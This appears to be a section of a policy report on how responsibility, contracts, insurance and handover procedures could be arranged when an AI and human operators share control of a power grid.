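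ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), published as the voluntary technical specification TS 8200, defines terms for a handover. A *control point* is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. A *transfer of control* changes who controls the system. One controller releases a set of control points (*disengagement*), and another takes them over (*engagement*, which can include a confirmation). A takeover request written in these terms would list each circuit breaker and transformer the operator is accepting.

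ISO/IEC TS 8200 also classifies any uncertain state as unsafe. By that definition, a grid is unsafe while nobody knows who controls a breaker, even if every customer has power. But the specification deliberately leaves open who or what the controller is, so a company still has to decide who answers for control decisions. The company would also have to adapt the terms, because the specification is about controlling an AI from outside, and on a grid the AI is itself one of the controllers. TS 8200 covers testing as well, but the company would have to run those tests on its own handovers.

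A handover on a grid could follow five steps:

1. The AI requests a takeover, naming the functions, the reason and the deadline.
2. The AI stops scheduling new actions unless they are urgent, and displays those already pending.
3. The operator confirms or cancels each pending action.
4. The operator accepts the named functions. The AI keeps them until it receives the acceptance.
5. If nobody accepts by the deadline, a *default holder* takes control.

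Markaj and colleagues use a similar acknowledgement to prevent a gap after one system has given up control and before the other has taken over. The procedure can still fail if used too often or too late. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated approval requests burden people, and that passing a problem to someone without enough context, time or expertise achieves nothing.

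The default holder of control must be able to do the job. On European trains, the driver may have to acknowledge a change to a different level of signalling supervision, and the train brakes automatically if the driver does not do so within five seconds of the change. A grid cannot brake, so its default holder might be conventional automation that runs a cautious fallback. The operator who has just failed to respond is the worst choice. Because equipment cannot answer for control decisions, the procedure must also name the company that does.

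### Actions under way and conflicting orders

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that an effective takeover depends partly on how the system handles actions already in progress. It might abort them at once, finish the current step or reverse them. For a power grid, the right choice depends on the action. If an AI plans to disconnect one line and connect another in its place, aborting halfway could leave a district without power. The supplier should therefore specify which steps belong together and what state the network will be in if the sequence stops partway.

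Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to block actions that were approved before the AI's authority changed but have not yet been carried out. The system keeps a number, called an *authority epoch*, and raises it whenever the AI's authority changes. Each approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved. A gateway just before the equipment, or whatever else the action affects, rejects any action with an old number. In Shajari's example, an AI trader has an order approved under epoch 41. While the order is in a queue, new evidence reduces the AI's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The gateway rejects the order, which then needs fresh approval.

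Shajari tested this with a set of trading rules and a simulated broker. Nobody has shown that it works on a grid, where the gateway would have to be close enough to the circuit breaker that no command could bypass it.

A company also needs a rule for conflicting orders. On Airbus airliners with sidesticks, the computer adds the two pilots' inputs if both move their sticks, and a voice warns of the dual input. Either pilot can take priority by pressing a button. Adding orders makes no sense for a circuit breaker, which is either open or closed. One sensible rule is that the operator's order takes priority, except over listed protective actions that people are too slow to take. Aviation has such an exception for collision-avoidance advice.

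A company can set the rule for whose orders take precedence inside its own control room, but a regulator has to set it where networks meet. The rule fails if manuals contradict each other, as they did before the Überlingen collision, or if the party whose order was overridden never finds out.

### Contracts between the companies

A contract can set out in advance who can seek compensation from whom. It can also include an *indemnity*, a promise to reimburse another party for certain losses, sometimes even if the promising party did nothing wrong.

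After the Piper Alpha explosion, the platform operator's side paid the victims and their families, then sought the money from its contractors, which had promised to indemnify it for deaths and injuries among their own employees. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the claims, even against contractors that had not caused the explosion. The indemnities allocated losses according to who employed the victim, which was much easier to prove than who caused the disaster. A grid contract could also allocate losses according to a simple recorded fact, such as whether a person confirmed the AI's action. The supplier could reimburse losses from any action its AI chose and no person confirmed, unless the grid company had changed the approved settings.

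Such a clause may be worth little in practice because software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the annual fee were €500,000 and the blackout cost €20 million, the grid company could recover only 2.5% of that. A small company may not be able to negotiate a higher cap, so a regulator might have to require minimum terms before it allows AI control. A contract also cannot remove the rights of customers who never signed it, or transfer a criminal conviction.

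### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance makes money available to pay for harm. A legislature can require it, and a regulator can make it a condition of AI control. The policy should cover any control decision, human or automated, because if one insurer covers staff mistakes and another covers software failures, they will argue about who was in control before either pays.

Insurers may refuse or exclude the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Much of the AI in control rooms is not generative, but insurers could exclude harm from it too. A fault shared by many customers of one supplier is also harder to insure than separate accidents.

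A compensation fund can cover what insurance does not. After an oil tanker spill, the shipowner's insurer normally pays first, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An international fund then pays further claims, up to a higher limit. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, so those that benefit from the trade share the cost of its worst accidents.

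Only a legislature or a treaty can impose a fund like this on a whole industry. A fund for grids could charge companies for each hour of AI control. Those hours are easy to count, but a careful company would pay the same rate as a careless one. Charging for failed handovers would reward care, but it would also give companies a reason not to report them.

### Fresh approval after a change

An approval relies on tests of a particular system, and those tests would no longer apply if a supplier installed a new model or a supervisor lowered a threshold. Zabolotnii's contract therefore ties each approval to particular versions of the software, rules and data. If any of these changes before the AI acts, the approval lapses.

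Requiring a full new approval for every change would discourage useful corrections. American medical regulators let the manufacturer of a device that uses AI submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they affect the risks. If the regulators approve the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

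A grid regulator could approve a similar plan. It might let the company set the transition period between 60 and 180 seconds once simulator tests were done, but require fresh approval for a retrained model. The company could install an urgent security fix at once, provided the AI only gave advice until the tests had been repeated. The plan would fail if the supplier could update the model without the company noticing, or if many small permitted changes added up to a different system.

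### A responsibility matrix for the grid company

A matrix can combine these instruments to show who is responsible in each situation. The one below follows the view that the operating organisation is responsible whether a person or the AI was in control. "Company" means the grid company, and the recourse column shows who may have to reimburse the party that paid.

| Situation | Who decides | Who explains to the regulator | Who pays those harmed | Who bears recourse | Evidence to keep |
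|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Operator | Company | Company | Supplier, if the advice was defective | The advice, the operator's screen and the time available |
| Joint control | Operator and AI, each for listed functions | Company | Company | Supplier, if a defect affected the AI's order | Who gave each order, and which order won |
| AI control | AI, within its operating limits | Company | Company | Supplier, if the AI was defective | Data received, software version and settings |
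| Transition period | AI, until the operator accepts | Company | Company | Supplier, if the request was late or hid an action | Request, pending actions and acceptance |
| Failed handover | Default holder | Company | Company | Supplier, if the request or fallback was defective | Alerts, responses and fallback commands |

The next version follows the view that responsibility passes with control. This requires someone to answer for the AI, in this case the supplier. The company pays for its operators' mistakes because it employs them.

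| Situation | Who decides | Who explains to the regulator | Who pays those harmed | Who bears recourse | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Operator | Operator | Company | Supplier, if the advice was defective | The advice, the operator's screen and the time available |
| Joint control | Operator and AI, each for listed functions | Operator or supplier, depending on whose order caused the harm | Company or supplier, on the same basis | The other one, if it contributed | Who gave each order, and which order caused the harm |
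| AI control | AI, within its operating limits | Supplier | Supplier | Company, if it altered approved settings | Exact start and end of AI control, plus settings |
| Transition period | AI, until the operator accepts | Supplier | Supplier | Company, if it shortened the period below the approved minimum | Synchronised times of request and acceptance |
| Failed handover | Default holder | Operator, if the request was valid and they could have responded; otherwise supplier | Company or supplier, on the same basis | The other one, if it contributed | Proof that the operator could see the request and had time to respond |

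Who decides is the same in both versions, and so is who pays in advice mode. The versions differ most during AI control and the transition period, when either the company or the supplier explains and pays, depending on the version. Under the second version, customers may have to wait while the company and the supplier argue over who pays. In the EU, neither version could take away an injured person's right to claim from the supplier of a defective AI.

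### Testing the matrix on difficult cases

In the invented blackout, the AI scheduled the switching action before the handover and the line tripped after it. This timing makes no difference under the first version, but the second needs an extra rule that an action stays in the row where the AI chose it until a person confirms it.

Authority epochs might have prevented this blackout. The epoch would have increased when the operator accepted control at 18:02:50, and the gateway would have rejected the switching action unless the operator approved it again. But the AI had taken control because an overload was less than five minutes away at 18:00:00. If the operator let the action lapse at 18:03:10, they would have had less than two minutes to find another remedy. The takeover request should therefore show what will happen without each pending action. Epochs would not help in the battery example,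 because nothing was pending at the handover; the briefing would have had to include how much power the battery had left.

Simultaneous orders cause a different problem. Suppose that, in joint control, the operator orders a breaker to close to restore power to a hospital, and the AI orders it to stay open to protect a damaged cable. If protective actions take precedence, the breaker stays open and the record shows why. Now suppose they give orders to two different breakers, and the orders are harmless separately but overload a line together. Precedence does not help here because the orders do not contradict each other. The company still answers under the first version. The second has no single answer, and the company and the supplier would have to divide the cost by degree.

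The matrix is least reliable when operators slowly drift into approving everything. The system stays in the advice row, and where responsibility passes with control, the operator has to explain decisions that the AI has effectively made. Banik and Hovakimyan's method for estimating *p* could give an early warning. After each opportunity to override, the new estimate is

λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 for an override, 0 for none)

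where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the estimate changes. If λ is 0.95 and the estimate starts at 0.3, twenty approvals in a row reduce it to about 0.11. They designed the estimate for an AI in control, so using it in advice mode is an adaptation. A low value should lead to simulator tests with deliberately bad recommendations. If the operator approves too many of those, the company should move the function to the AI control row until it has fixed the problem.

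Finally, suppose the supplier updates the model overnight and the new version makes a bad decision the next evening. If the company always answers, it pays for damage caused by a version it may never have tested, then claims from the supplier. If responsibility passes with control, the supplier answers for a decision made under AI control, but in advice mode the operator has to explain why they followed advice from a model they did not know had changed. If approvals lapsed after every update, the system would return to advice mode until the company had tested the new version. However, if the update arrived while the AI was running part of the network, the lapse would force an unplanned handover. The contract should therefore allow updates only while people control the functions concerned, and require the supplier to keep the previous version ready to restore.
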